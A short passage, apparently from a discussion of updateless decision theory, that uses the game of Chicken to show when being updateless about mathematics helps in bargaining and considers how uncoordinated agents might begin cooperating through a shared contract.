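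The commenter asked for an example from bargaining in which being updateless about mathematics helps, and the exchange ended without one. Chicken provides a partial example. Suppose one driver can prove what the other will do and goes straight whenever the other would give way. An agent that updates on its computations works this out and swerves, for a payoff of 1. An agent that goes straight regardless gets 3, because the first driver foresees this and swerves. But if both drivers go straight regardless, each gets −10.

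Updating on mathematics may also help agents start cooperating. A comment on *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a post from March 2026, argues that choosing a policy in advance works well for agents that are already coordinated, such as one person at different times, but can't create coordination between agents that have never considered each other. For that, each agent has to start letting some new computation guide its behaviour, such as a contract they all share. Signing the contract may break the consistency that UDT agents value. Agents also have to decide whether to sign based on their general values, because nobody can work out what the contract will require until it is clear who has signed.
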